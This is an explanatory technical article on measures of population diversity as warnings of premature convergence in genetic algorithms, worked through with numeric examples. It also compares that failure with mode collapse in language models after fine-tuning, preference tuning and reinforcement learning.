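# Diversity measures as early warnings of premature convergence in evolutionary search and of mode collapse in AI model outputs

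## Premature convergence, mode collapse and how far they correspond

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates a population of candidate solutions. Engineers use it when they can score a solution, such as a bridge design or a school timetable, but have no specialised method for calculating the best one. Its classic failure is premature convergence, in which the population becomes uniform around a solution worse than others it could have reached. A uniform population has little variety left to recombine, so people who run these algorithms watch for its loss during the run.

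A large language model, an AI system that writes text, can fail in a way that looks similar to premature convergence. When asked the same question many times, it may keep giving the same few answers, although many others would be acceptable. This is called mode collapse, and it tends to appear after the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The warning signs used in evolutionary search may or may not work for mode collapse, because the two processes lose variety in different ways.

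### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

The genetic algorithm, the best-known type of evolutionary algorithm, traditionally writes each candidate as a string of bits. *An Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find the number x between 0 and 1 with the highest fitness, the score the algorithm tries to raise. Fitness peaks at x = 0.2 and falls steeply on both sides (the tabulated scores fit the curve exp(−25|x − 0.2|)). Each candidate is a ten-bit binary number, so 0001010010 stands for 82/1,024, or about 0.08.

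The algorithm begins each generation by evaluating the candidates' fitness. The string 0001010010 scores 0.05, and 1011101011, which stands for 0.73, scores 0.000002. The algorithm then selects parents at random, with a bias towards the fitter candidates. In the traditional scheme, a candidate's expected number of copies among the parents is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness, so a candidate with twice the average fitness gets two copies on average.

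Recombination, or crossover, cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps their tails. Cutting the two strings above after the second bit yields 0011101011 and 1001010010. The first stands for 0.23 and scores 0.47, more than nine times as much as its better parent. The second stands for 0.58, scores almost nothing and will probably leave no offspring. Selection in proportion to fitness would hardly ever pick the parent at 0.73, so this example shows a possible result of crossover rather than a typical one. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a probability of typically 0.001, which changes only about one ten-bit offspring in a hundred. The offspring replace the old population and the loop starts again.

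Selection alone is enough to make a population uniform. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, left crossover and mutation out and followed the share of the population that each type of candidate holds. Under the traditional scheme, a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. In their example one better candidate starts among 200, with 1.5 times the fitness of the rest. After t generations its copies make up an expected share of

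1.5ᵗ / (1.5ᵗ + 199).

That comes to less than 4% after five generations, 22% after ten, 69% after fifteen and 94% after twenty. By generation 27 the old type has one member left or none. The curve is S-shaped, so little seems to change at first, and then most of the variety disappears within about ten generations.

A smaller advantage makes this much slower. A type with only 5% higher fitness needs about 109 generations to reach half the population. But many algorithms select by rank rather than raw score, so the size of the advantage doesn't matter. In binary tournament selection, for instance, the algorithm picks two members at random and copies the better one into the pool of parents. The share of the population that is *not* the best type then squares each generation, so the expected share of a single best candidate among 200 grows to 47% after seven generations and 99% after ten. Goldberg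 and Deb suspected that such rapid growth causes premature convergence in one popular scheme, Genitor, and that this is partly why its users needed large or multiple populations.

Beasley and colleagues point out that a finite population also drifts towards uniformity by chance, even when every candidate has the same fitness. A bit value that happens to become common is as likely to become more common as less, and once every member carries it, crossover cannot bring the other value back. Schraudolph and Belew (1992) describe a related effect in *Dynamic Parameter Encoding for Genetic Algorithms*. Early in a search, the last few bits of a binary number barely affect its score, so they settle on arbitrary values, partly through drift and partly because they happen to sit in strings whose leading bits are good. Uniformity in those bits therefore doesn't show that the search has compared the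 alternatives and found them worse.

### When convergence is premature

The usual criterion for convergence goes back to Kenneth De Jong's 1975 dissertation. As Beasley and colleagues report it, a gene has converged when 95% of the population share its value, and the population has converged when all of its genes have. A gene is one encoded parameter of the solution, in the simplest case a single bit. In a population of 200, a gene has converged when at least 190 members have the same value for it.

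Convergence is never complete because mutation keeps reintroducing the losing value, so the threshold is set at 95% rather than 100%. Schraudolph and Belew derived the level at which selection and mutation balance for a single bit, and their formula shows how much the result depends on the threshold. At a mutation rate of 0.001, a bit value that reduces its carriers' fitness by 2% survives in just under 5% of the population, so the gene barely qualifies as converged. If the reduction is 1%, the losing value settles at about 9%, and the gene never meets the criterion through selection alone, however long the run lasts. The 95% threshold is therefore a convention, and it is sensible to adjust it to the mutation rate.

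The criterion does not include fitness, so it can show that a population has converged but not that it converged prematurely. Convergence is premature when a better solution existed elsewhere in the search space and the population failed to reach it. Dymek, in a thesis for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, described such a population as dominated by "locally optimal, but globally inferior, solutions".

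Suppose the curve in the example had a second peak at x = 0.8, with a height of 0.6, compared with 1 for the main peak. A population that gathers there consists of copies of 1100110011, which differs from the string for 0.2, 0011001101, in nine bits. Crossover between identical strings produces the same string again, so only mutation can produce new ones. If a mutation flips the leading bit, the offspring lands on 0.3, where it scores about 0.08 against a population average near 0.6. It can expect 0.14 copies in the next generation, so its line almost certainly dies out and the population stays at the lower peak. If the same number of strings had gathered at 0.2 instead, every count of shared bits would have been the same, but the run would have succeeded in reaching the main peak.

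In one experiment, Schraudolph and Belew ran a genetic algorithm, modified to zoom in on promising regions, on a test function with 25 optima. The population showed very little convergence for some 13,000 evaluations, then quickly became uniform once the search had ruled out the other optima and closed in on the best one. A warning triggered by loss of diversity would therefore have gone off just as the algorithm solved the problem. They also concluded that nothing in a run can, in general, indicate a better optimum outside the region being searched. This limits every measure computed from the population alone, including the two most common ones, population diversity and the gap between average and best fitness. Such measures can detect convergence, but someone has to know or guess what other optima were available to judge whether it was premature.

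### Sampling from a language model, and the training that narrows it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words. Repeated sampling, which means drawing many outputs from one model for the same prompt, indicates what the model tends to produce.

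Temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have about 91% and 9% at T = 0.6, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time. A low temperature can therefore make any model look collapsed, and comparing two models means little unless both ran at the same temperature.

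Temperature only reweights the model's probabilities after training. It also applies to all tokens alike, so a setting high enough to bring back a neglected good answer also makes nonsense more likely. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier work that found temperature cannot recover the diversity that training removed.

The training in question starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, and it usually has three stages:

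- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers. The model shifts probability towards answers like the examples, so a narrow set of examples tends to make for narrow output.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one to the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
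- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model answer questions itself, and rewards it when an automatic check finds the answer correct. An ordinary reward of this kind pays nothing for variety: a model with one reliable solution earns as much as a model with ten.

Karouzos and colleagues compared how each training stage changed diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, all at a temperature of 0.6, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version was trained in SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models. That stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and RLVR restored 4. The "Instruct" version, whose examples came from a broader range of sources, lost 38% in SFT, then another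 23 points in DPO and 5 in RLVR. A third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

So the same method can be nearly harmless in one sequence and harmful in another. The researchers consider the training data the likelier explanation, but the comparison is confounded because the Instruct version began its SFT from the Think version, which had already narrowed, so its 38% is partly a recovery. These results all come from one model family at one fairly small size.

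Mode collapse is a model concentrating its outputs on a few of the acceptable answers. The word "acceptable" limits the term to harmful losses of diversity, much as "premature" does for convergence in evolutionary algorithms. Sixteen versions of one plot in reply to a request for a short story are a collapse, whereas sixteen identical correct answers to a sum are what the user wanted. Some of the diversity that training removes consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues separate the loss of wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones.

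Premature convergence and mode collapse still differ in why the lost variety matters. In an ordinary optimisation run, diversity is a means of finding a good solution, and an engineer who wants one good bridge does not mind if the final population contains nothing else. A model's user may want the variety itself. Karouzos and colleagues report that in creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of paired comparisons, which would count as success in ordinary optimisation, but the diversity of their stories fell by 63%.

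### The correspondence and where it fails

| Evolutionary algorithm | Language model |
|---|---|
| Individual | One sampled output |
| Population | Batch of samples for the same prompt |
| Fitness | Reward |
| Generation | Training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through or after training) |

The table fits RLVR best. In RLVR, the model's own answers are the candidates, an automatic check scores them, and each update makes the successful ones more likely. A correct answer that is already common gets more chances to earn a reward, and it can crowd out equally correct answers somewhat as a fitter type takes over a population. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity during RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. SFT has no real counterpart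 to the fitness row, because the model imitates answers that somebody else chose and no one scores its own.

The population row has a deeper problem. Individuals in an evolutionary algorithm descend from one another. If no member of generation 30 carries a 0 in the first position, crossover cannot put one into generation 31, so low diversity now is a cause of low diversity later. Repeated samples from a model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) are independent draws, so their order carries no information and a batch with low diversity does not make the next one less diverse. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from 44% of batches of 16 by chance, and it remains just as likely to appear in the next batch. An absence affects later answers only when training uses the batch, as RLVR does, because an answer that never comes up cannot be rewarded.

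Diversity loss is also less permanent in a model than in an evolving population. A bit value that has vanished from a population stays lost until mutation happens to restore it. A model that has almost stopped giving an answer normally still assigns it some small probability, and new training data can raise that probability again. When Olmo 3's developers retrained the narrowed Think model on the broader Instruct examples, it regained a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost.

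The independence of a language model's samples matters most for early warning, because one batch measures only the model's current diversity. More sampling from the same weights makes that measurement more precise but does not show whether the range of answers is shrinking. Detecting a trend requires a series of checkpoints, each sampled with the same prompts and at the same temperature. An evolutionary algorithm produces such a series as it runs, since every generation can be measured. With a language model, someone has to save the checkpoints and pay for the sampling, and the checkpoints must be close enough together to catch a decline while it is happening. The Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues compared mostly mark the ends of stages, and the Think model's loss of diversity happened almost entirely within the first stage, so a monitor that sampled only those checkpoints would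 have found the diversity intact at one and mostly gone at the next.

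## The gap between average and best fitness

The warning sign that requires the least computation in evolutionary search is the fitness gap, which is the best fitness in the population minus the average. It can be calculated easily from scores the algorithm already has. In a scattered population, most members score well below the best one, so the gap is wide. As copies of good solutions fill the population, the average rises towards the best and the gap closes.

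Srinivas and Patnaik (1994), in *Adaptive Probabilities of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Algorithms*, used the gap as a "yardstick" for detecting convergence. They illustrated it with a run that settled on a local optimum, a peak higher than its surroundings but lower than the best one. The gap shrank as the population gathered at a fitness of 0.5, when 1.0 was possible. They also proposed using the gap to set the rates of crossover and mutation, raising them when the population was getting stuck and lowering them while it was still scattered.

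### The first rule

The crossover rate is the probability that a selected pair of parents undergoes crossover at all. Engineers usually fix it, and the mutation rate, before the run. Srinivas and Patnaik first made them inversely proportional to the gap, where fmax is the best fitness, favg the average, and k1 and k2 are constants:

crossover rate = k1 / (fmax − favg)

mutation rate = k2 / (fmax − favg)

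If the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.02, both rates rise twentyfold. (They would need a ceiling in practice, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and these formulas grow without limit as the gap approaches zero.)

Srinivas and Patnaik dropped this rule because the gap also closes when the population gathers at the global optimum. The rule then raises mutation just as it would at a local optimum, and because it gives every member the same rates, it breaks up the best solutions along with the worst. They concluded that the population might never settle on the global optimum, and that the algorithm would certainly need more generations.

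### The final rule

Their remedy was to protect good members and disrupt poor ones. A member whose fitness f is at or above the average gets

mutation rate = k2 (fmax − f) / (fmax − favg)

and a member below the average gets a constant rate, k4. The crossover rule has the same form:

crossover rate = k1 (fmax − f′) / (fmax − favg)

Here f′ is the fitness of the better parent, and a pair whose better parent is below average gets the constant k3. Srinivas and Patnaik set k1 and k3 to 1.0, and k2 and k4 to 0.5. At a mutation rate of 0.5, each bit is as likely to flip as not, so below-average members become new random guesses. The formula gives the best member a rate of zero. If left unchanged, that member can multiply until it fills the population, so Srinivas and Patnaik also added a default mutation rate of 0.005 for every member.

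Two populations of five show what happened to the gap in this rule. The table leaves out the default rate.

| Member | Fitness in a scattered population | Fitness in a bunched population | Mutation rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

The scattered population has an average fitness of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, while the bunched one has an average of 0.48 and a gap of 0.02. Yet the second-best member gets the same value in both, since 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.25 in the scattered population and 0.5 × 0.01/0.02 = 0.25 in the bunched one.

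The same result holds whenever every fitness is multiplied by a positive number a and then has a constant b added. The constant drops out of both differences, leaving [a(fmax − f)] / [a(fmax − favg)], and a cancels. Here, the bunched scores are the scattered ones multiplied by 0.05, plus 0.455. The final rule therefore does not respond to the size of the gap, so it lacks the alarm that motivated the first rule. It uses the gap only as a unit for measuring how far each member falls short of the best.

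The rates still depend on the shape of the fitness distribution, sometimes unhelpfully. Suppose 99 members of a population of 100 are identical, with a fitness of 0.5, and the other has a fitness of 0.1. The 99 clones all have the maximum fitness, so they get only the default mutation rate of 0.005. That is lower than the 0.008 that Srinivas and Patnaik used for the ordinary algorithm in their experiments, although this population has almost converged. If the lower-scoring member disappears, the formula divides zero by zero. A preliminary version of the rule in the same paper also assigns k4 to members exactly at the average, which would then turn the whole population into random strings.

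### What the experiments show

Srinivas and Patnaik compared the final rule with an ordinary genetic algorithm with a crossover rate of 0.65 and a mutation rate of 0.008. For the problems below, they used populations of 100 and ran each algorithm 30 times from random starts. They counted a run as stuck if it had not reached the global optimum by the generation limit.

| Problem | Generation limit | Runs stuck, fixed rates | Runs stuck, adaptive rates |
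|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Four-bit parity network | 500 | 18 | 0 |
| Encoder network | 500 | 26 | 0 |
| f5 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| f6 | 200 | 23 | 6 |
| f7 | 500 | 21 | 5 |
| Order-3 deceptive | 200 | 8 | 9 |

In the first three problems, the algorithm looks for the weights of a small neural network. The XOR network, for example, must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The function f5 has 25 sharp spikes of different heights, and f6 and f7 have many local optima arranged in rings. The deceptive function sums the scores of five blocks of three bits. A block of 111 scores 30 and a block of 000 scores 28, but any block with two 1s scores zero, so selection tends to lead the population away from the best answer.

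The adaptive rule clearly did better on six of the seven problems, and the difference of one run on the deceptive function is too small to be meaningful. The adaptive rule also found the shortest tour of 30 cities in 7 runs out of 10 and of 105 cities in 4 out of 10, while the fixed rates never found either. But the advantage depended on the problem. On a test function with a single peak, the fixed rates were slightly faster, averaging 24 generations against 28. When Srinivas and Patnaik added many local optima to that function, the fixed rates got stuck in 13 runs and the adaptive ones in 4.

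It is harder to tell which part of the rule caused the improvement, because the rule simultaneously protects the best member, randomises the below-average ones and raises the overall level of mutation. Srinivas and Patnaik's plots show that the ordinary algorithm often loses its best solution. Elitism, a standard technique that copies the best member unchanged into the next generation, would have prevented this without adaptive rates.

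The fixed rates were also a weak baseline. Cervantes and Stephens (2009), in *Limitations of Existing Mutation Rate Heuristics*, argue that any fixed mutation rate is likely to be suboptimal, because the best rate changes with the state of the population. Varying the rates might therefore improve results, whatever the reason for the variation. Karafotias, Hoogendoorn and Eiben (2013), in *Why parameter control mechanisms should be benchmarked against random variation*, note that researchers had published many adaptive schemes that beat fixed settings, but very few had investigated why. Srinivas and Patnaik did not compare their rates with randomly varying ones. In any case, the success of a rule that ignores the size of the gap would not be evidence that the gap gives a useful warning.

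Later experiments suggest that the gap is unnecessary. In *A Rank based Adaptive Mutation in Genetic Algorithm*, Basak (2021) set each member's mutation rate by its rank alone, from zero for the best to 0.1 for the worst. In 200 runs on f7 with a population of 20, this method reached the global optimum 82.5% of the time, compared with 34% for rates based on fitness and 4% for a fixed rate of 0.05. With a population of 10, the figures were 63%, 27% and 2.5%.

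Basak's fitness-based formula, the maximum rate multiplied by (1 − f/fmax), is simpler than the 1994 rule. For the second-best member in the table of five, it gives 22% of the maximum rate in the scattered population and only 2% in the bunched one. Mutation therefore becomes rarer as the population bunches together, the opposite of what Srinivas and Patnaik wanted. The comparison is evidence against Basak's formula in very small populations, and only indirectly against the 1994 rule.

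Gregor and Spalek (2016), in *Fitness-based Adaptive Control of Parameters in Genetic Programming*, tested the 1994 rule on a problem in which a small evolved program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. The ordinary algorithm never found a perfect program in five runs, and the adaptive rule did worse. They object that the rule nearly excludes the best members from crossover, so their genetic material contributes little to new solutions. Five runs are too few to establish much, but the objection is fair, and elitism would protect the best member without keeping it out of crossover.

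Their own scheme tracked average fitness over time instead. When the average had barely risen for several generations, the algorithm switched to a high mutation rate while keeping a copy of the best member. Two of five runs then found a perfect program. Unlike the final 1994 rule, this scheme has a working warning signal. But the average also stops rising once a population has settled on the global optimum, so the signal is as ambiguous as the gap.

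### Whether the gap detects a stall

None of these experiments measured how well the gap works as a detector. Measuring that would require recording the gap in every generation of a set of runs, choosing a threshold in advance, and counting how often a low gap came before failure and how often it came before success. Srinivas and Patnaik reported that the gap behaved as expected in all their experiments, but they did not give these counts.

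The final rule also makes the gap harder to interpret. In the XOR run that Srinivas and Patnaik plotted, average fitness rose quickly for five generations and then stayed nearly flat until about the fifteenth. During that time the best solution found was a local optimum with fitness 0.92. The rule turned below-average members into random strings in every generation, which held the average down and kept the gap open. Srinivas and Patnaik took the low average as a sign that the population was still scattered, and the run later found the global optimum. Still, anyone watching for the gap to close would have had no warning of the stall, which lasted about ten generations.

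*Dynamic Mutation Rate Control in Genetic Algorithms Using Convergence and Diversity Metrics* (Pretsel and Shuvar, 2025) comes closest to a proper test. Pretsel and Shuvar ran a genetic algorithm 20 times on each of a set of benchmark functions, recorded six statistics per generation, and trained a classifier to recognise the generations in which the population had converged. Two of the statistics, the variance and standard deviation of fitness, measure the spread of scores much as the gap does. Neither was among the four most informative for any of the eight functions they list; entropy, distances between strings and counts of distinct members all ranked higher.

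I expect the gap would have performed similarly, but Pretsel and Shuvar did not include it. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the classifier may have split the credit between them, making both look less useful than they are.

### Populations that defeat the gap

A small gap can be a false alarm, because very different solutions may have nearly the same fitness. For example, on the curve that peaks at x = 0.2, half the population might be 0001100110 (about 0.1) and the other half 0100110011 (about 0.3). These strings lie on opposite sides of the peak and score 0.081 and 0.082, so the gap is only about 0.0006, but they differ in five of their ten bits. Cutting both after the fourth bit and swapping tails produces 0001110011 and 0100100110, which both score about 0.11. A single crossover thus improves on the best member by more than a third, even though the population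 looks converged when judged by its gap.

This happens in real problems too. In their survey *Exploration and Exploitation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Črepinšek, Liu and Mernik (2013) point out that a population can have many differences in its encoded solutions but few in fitness. They cite work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Strategies with different rules can earn the same score, for instance when they all end up cooperating. Li and Maeda had used only the maximum and average fitness to steer an earlier algorithm. In *Fuzzy Adaptive Search Method for Parallel GA Based on Diversity Measure* (2008), they added a measure of how much the encoded solutions differ.

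The gap can also fail to show that a population has almost no variety left. Suppose 99 clones score 0.5 and one outlier scores 0.9. The average is 0.504 and the gap is 0.396, practically the same as in the scattered population of five. Yet 99% of the members are identical, above the usual 95% criterion for convergence. Under selection in proportion to fitness, the outlier would have about 1.8 copies on average among the next parents. If the algorithm draws those parents independently, the chance that it draws no copy of the outlier is still about one in six. The gap would then fall to zero, but only long after the population had lost its variety.

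Gregor and Spalek found something similar when they tried a more drastic remedy for stalling. They kept a small part of the population and replaced the rest with random newcomers. The newcomers scored at most 4 out of a possible 89, so the average must have dropped and the gap must have widened. Selection then discarded nearly all of them and filled the next generation almost entirely with copies of the best survivor. The results were worse than with no intervention. A wide gap therefore doesn't guarantee the diversity that produced it will last even one more generation.

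A population with members at every level of fitness can still search poorly. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg, 2006) tested a selection scheme that spreads the population across fitness levels, which tends to keep the gap wide. On a hard logic problem, the scheme maximised diversity across the whole population, but the fitter members varied little and the search performed poorly.

The gap between average and best fitness cannot distinguish convergence on the true optimum from premature convergence, because it is zero whether every member of the population is at the main peak or at a lower one. A count of shared bits has the same limitation. Srinivas and Patnaik could call 0.5 a local optimum in their illustration only because they knew the maximum was 1.0.

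### Changing the fitness scale

The size of the gap also depends on how the engineer chose to score fitness. Dividing the gap by the best fitness removes the units, but the result still depends on any constant added to the scores. In the scattered population of five, the gap is 44% of the best fitness. Adding 10 to every score reduces that to less than 4%, although the solutions and the differences between their scores stay the same.

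Taking logarithms of the scores can even reverse which of two populations has the wider gap. A second population might have fitnesses of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Scores can easily be this uneven early in a search, as the two parents' scores were in the crossover example. This population's gap is 0.078, about a fifth of the scattered population's 0.4. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, its gap is 2 and the scattered population's is 0.36. An alarm set to go off below 0.1 would flag the second population on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one.

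Under tournament selection, taking logarithms of fitness doesn't affect the search, because it preserves the order of the members. The same random numbers would select the same parents in every generation, but the gap between average and best fitness would differ between the two scales.

Adding a constant to every fitness score, or multiplying every score by a constant, does not change the rates set by the final 1994 rule, but taking logarithms does. In the scattered population, taking logarithms lowers the second-best member's mutation rate from 0.25 to 0.15 and the third's from 0.5 to 0.36. Rates based on rank, like Basak's, stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order. However, they ignore the distances between scores, so in a population of five with no ties, the second-best member gets a quarter of the maximum rate whether the search has just begun or has nearly converged.

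## Population diversity and whether its loss predicts stalling

Very different candidates can have the same score, so the fitness gap can close while a population still has plenty of variety. Most measures of population diversity avoid this problem by comparing the candidates themselves. But a population that looks varied under one definition of difference can look almost uniform under another.

For example, a population might contain three copies of the string 000111 and three of 111000. If fitness is the number of 1s, as in the test problem OneMax, every member scores 3, while the best possible string, 111111, scores 6.

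### Positions that still vary

Leung, Gao and Xu (1997), in *Degree of Population Diversity*, proposed a measure that in effect counts the positions where the population still contains both a 0 and a 1. A position counts if its bits, added up across the N members, total neither 0 nor N. In the example, every position has a total of 3, so the count, written δ, is 6 out of 6.

The count matters because crossover can only rearrange values that are already present. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (Bhattacharya, 2015) restates the result that a genetic algorithm without mutation can reach only 2^δ different strings. The example population could still reach all 64 six-bit strings, and each position that becomes uniform halves that number.

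Leung and colleagues proved that without mutation, δ falls to zero with probability one, because chance drift affects any finite population. In the example, if selection draws six parents independently from six equally fit members, the probability that all six come from one camp is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Each generation has at least a small chance of some such loss, and nothing can reverse it, so it eventually happens at every position.

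The proof also applies to runs that succeed, so δ, like the 95% criterion, cannot show whether convergence was premature.

The count also gives a position split 199 to 1 the same weight as one split evenly, which makes it oversensitive when mutation is on. If a population of 200 has converged completely and mutation then flips each bit with a probability of 0.001, about 18% of positions will contain at least one flipped bit. With 1,000 members the figure is 63%, although the population is just as converged.

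### Distances between members

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. A common measure of diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs. In the example, 9 of the 15 pairs combine one member from each camp and differ in all six positions. The other 6 pairs each contain two identical strings, so the mean is 9 × 6 / 15 = 3.6.

There is a shortcut that avoids comparing the pairs. If a share p of the members has a 1 at some position, then pN members differ there from (1 − p)N others. That makes p(1 − p)N² differing pairs out of N(N − 1)/2, so the position adds

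2p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1)

to the mean distance, and the total is the sum over all positions. The factor N/(N − 1) is a correction for finite populations, equal to 1.2 for six members and 1.002 for 500. Each position in the example adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which gives 3.6 again.

Wineberg and Oppacher (2003), in *The Underlying Similarity of Diversity Measures Used in Evolutionary Computation*, showed that diversity over all pairs can be computed in a single pass through the population. For a population of 500, this replaces 124,750 comparisons. They also argued that the distance between all pairs underlies the other diversity measures in the field, even the entropy of gene frequencies, whose formula looks quite different.

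The mean distance has a weakness because it depends only on how often each value occurs at each position. Shuffling the values at each position among the members leaves it unchanged. This could turn the two camps of clones into six different strings, and the mean distance would still be 3.6.

When candidates consist of real numbers, researchers often use the distance to the average point. They find the average position x̄ of the population, measure how far each member xᵢ lies from it, and divide the mean of these distances by the length D of the search space's diagonal:

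diversity = (1 / ND) × Σ |xᵢ − x̄|

Ursem built this measure into a "diversity-guided" evolutionary algorithm that switches between two modes. In exploiting mode, it selects and recombines as usual. When diversity falls below a lower threshold, it switches to exploring mode, where it only mutates until diversity exceeds an upper threshold. Bhattacharya gives the thresholds as 0.000005 and 0.25.

A population scattered at random over a space with many dimensions scores about 0.29. With these settings, the algorithm therefore waits until the population has shrunk almost to a single point, then scatters it nearly as widely as a random one. That may be a good way to restart a search, but the threshold is too low to give early warning, because the population has already converged by the time it reaches it.

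The average point can also lie where there are no candidates. If half the population is at one corner of the space and half is at the opposite corner, every member is half a diagonal from the average. The score is then 0.5, far higher than for a randomly scattered population.

### Distinct programs, fitness classes and family trees

Genetic programming evolves small computer programs, usually written as trees of instructions. The trees have different shapes and sizes, so they have no fixed positions to compare. The simplest alternative is to count the distinct programs. Gustafson (2004), in *An Analysis of Diversity in Genetic Programming*, considers this probably the least informative measure, and the most common because it is easy to use. Two programs that differ only in a useless instruction count as distinct, just like two that work in unrelated ways.

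A measure that Rosca introduced in 1995 uses fitness instead. It groups the members into classes by score and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the population in class k. Entropy is zero when all members have the same score and highest when they are spread evenly over many scores. According to Gustafson, Rosca found that populations appeared to be stuck in local optima when entropy stayed flat or kept falling from one generation to the next. This is one of the few proposals that amounts to an actual alarm.

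Entropy has an advantage over the fitness gap if each distinct score forms its own class. Taking logarithms of the scores then leaves entropy unchanged, because tied members stay tied. But when scores vary continuously, exact ties may be rare, and the user may have to choose a class width. Entropy also misses any variety among members with equal scores. In the example, it is zero even though half the population is the exact opposite of the other half.

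*Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Gabor, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2018) measures diversity by shared ancestry. A member's distance to itself is 0. Its distance to any other member is 1 plus the smaller of its two parents' distances to that member. A parent and child are 1 apart, siblings 2 and first cousins 4, and unrelated members get a fixed maximum distance. The algorithm divides a member's average distance by this maximum and adds the result to its fitness as a bonus. For measures of this kind, comparing each member with only five others picked at random worked almost as well as comparing it with the whole population.

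Measuring diversity by ancestry avoids the need to define distance for each problem, which can be hard for programs or other complicated structures. Gabor and colleagues report that it performs similarly to measures designed for the specific problem. But ancestry is only a proxy for difference, so two copies of 000111 that descend from unrelated founders would be counted as maximally different.

### Three populations of six strings

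Comparing the two camps with two other populations shows the disagreement between the measures more clearly. The "cluster" is the six strings that differ from 111000 in exactly one bit: 011000, 101000, 110000, 111100, 111010 and 111001. The "staircase" is 100000, 110000, 111000, 111100, 111110 and 111111. The table omits ancestry because it cannot be worked out from the strings without a family record.

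| Measure | Two camps | Cluster | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that vary | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean pairwise Hamming distance | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Distance to the average point | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Distinct strings | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Entropy over fitness classes (bits) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The two camps are the most diverse population by either distance measure and the least diverse by entropy or number of distinct strings. If a population changed from the staircase to the two camps, its diversity would rise by more than half as measured by Hamming distance but fall sharply as measured by entropy.

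The rows also don't show how close each population is to improving. If crossover pairs a member of one camp with a member of the other and cuts after the third bit, one offspring is 111111, the best possible string. With random pairing and a random cut, this happens in 12% of matings. In the cluster, where all six strings are distinct, no single crossover can produce a string with more than five 1s.

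### Tests on populations with known diversity

Corriveau, Guilbault and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Genotypic Diversity Measurements Exploited in Real-Coded Representation*, tested several diversity measures on populations they had constructed. They scattered 100 points over a two-dimensional space and assigned them to one, two or four sites. Over 51 steps, they shrank the area around each site until every point lay exactly on its site. The tests involved no selection, crossover or mutation, so they show how well a measure describes convergence but not whether it predicts failure.

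The mean pairwise distance ended at 48% for two sites and 75% for four, even though the 100 points by then occupied only two or four locations. These percentages are shares of the highest diversity recorded so far in the run, a common way to normalise. The initial population therefore always scores 100%, even if it covers only a small corner of the search space, so the same percentage can represent very different amounts of diversity in two runs.

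Corriveau and colleagues then set three requirements, adapted from work on biological diversity. First, adding a new, distinct member should not lower diversity, and an evenly spread population should have the highest diversity. Second, duplicates should not raise diversity. Third, diversity should fall as members move closer together.

Mean pairwise distance fails all of these. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have a mean distance of 1.14. Adding a fifth point in the centre lowers the mean to 0.97, but adding it on top of a corner lowers the mean only to 1.02, so a duplicate scores higher than a new location. In a larger test, 100 points piled on two opposite corners scored 1.43, while 100 points spread evenly over the whole square scored 1.16.

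The entropy of gene values failed in another way. For each coordinate separately, it divides the range into intervals and measures how evenly the population fills them. A hundred points along a diagonal line scored 4.61, twice as much as a hundred points covering the whole square in a grid, because the line has 100 different values on each coordinate and the grid has only ten.

None of the four measures tested met all three requirements. The best one, which adds up the area covered by small squares around the points and counts overlaps once, met two. But it gave the same result whether the occupied sites were close together or far apart, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These failures weaken Wineberg and Oppacher's case that the choice of measure hardly matters, because measures can share a mathematical basis and still rank populations differently.

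The requirements equate diversity with coverage of the search space, which is a reasonable definition but not the only one. By that definition, the two groups of strings have almost converged, and a reading of 48% is an error. The higher reading is arguably more useful for an algorithm that can combine the two groups in one crossover.

### Diversity and success in genetic programming

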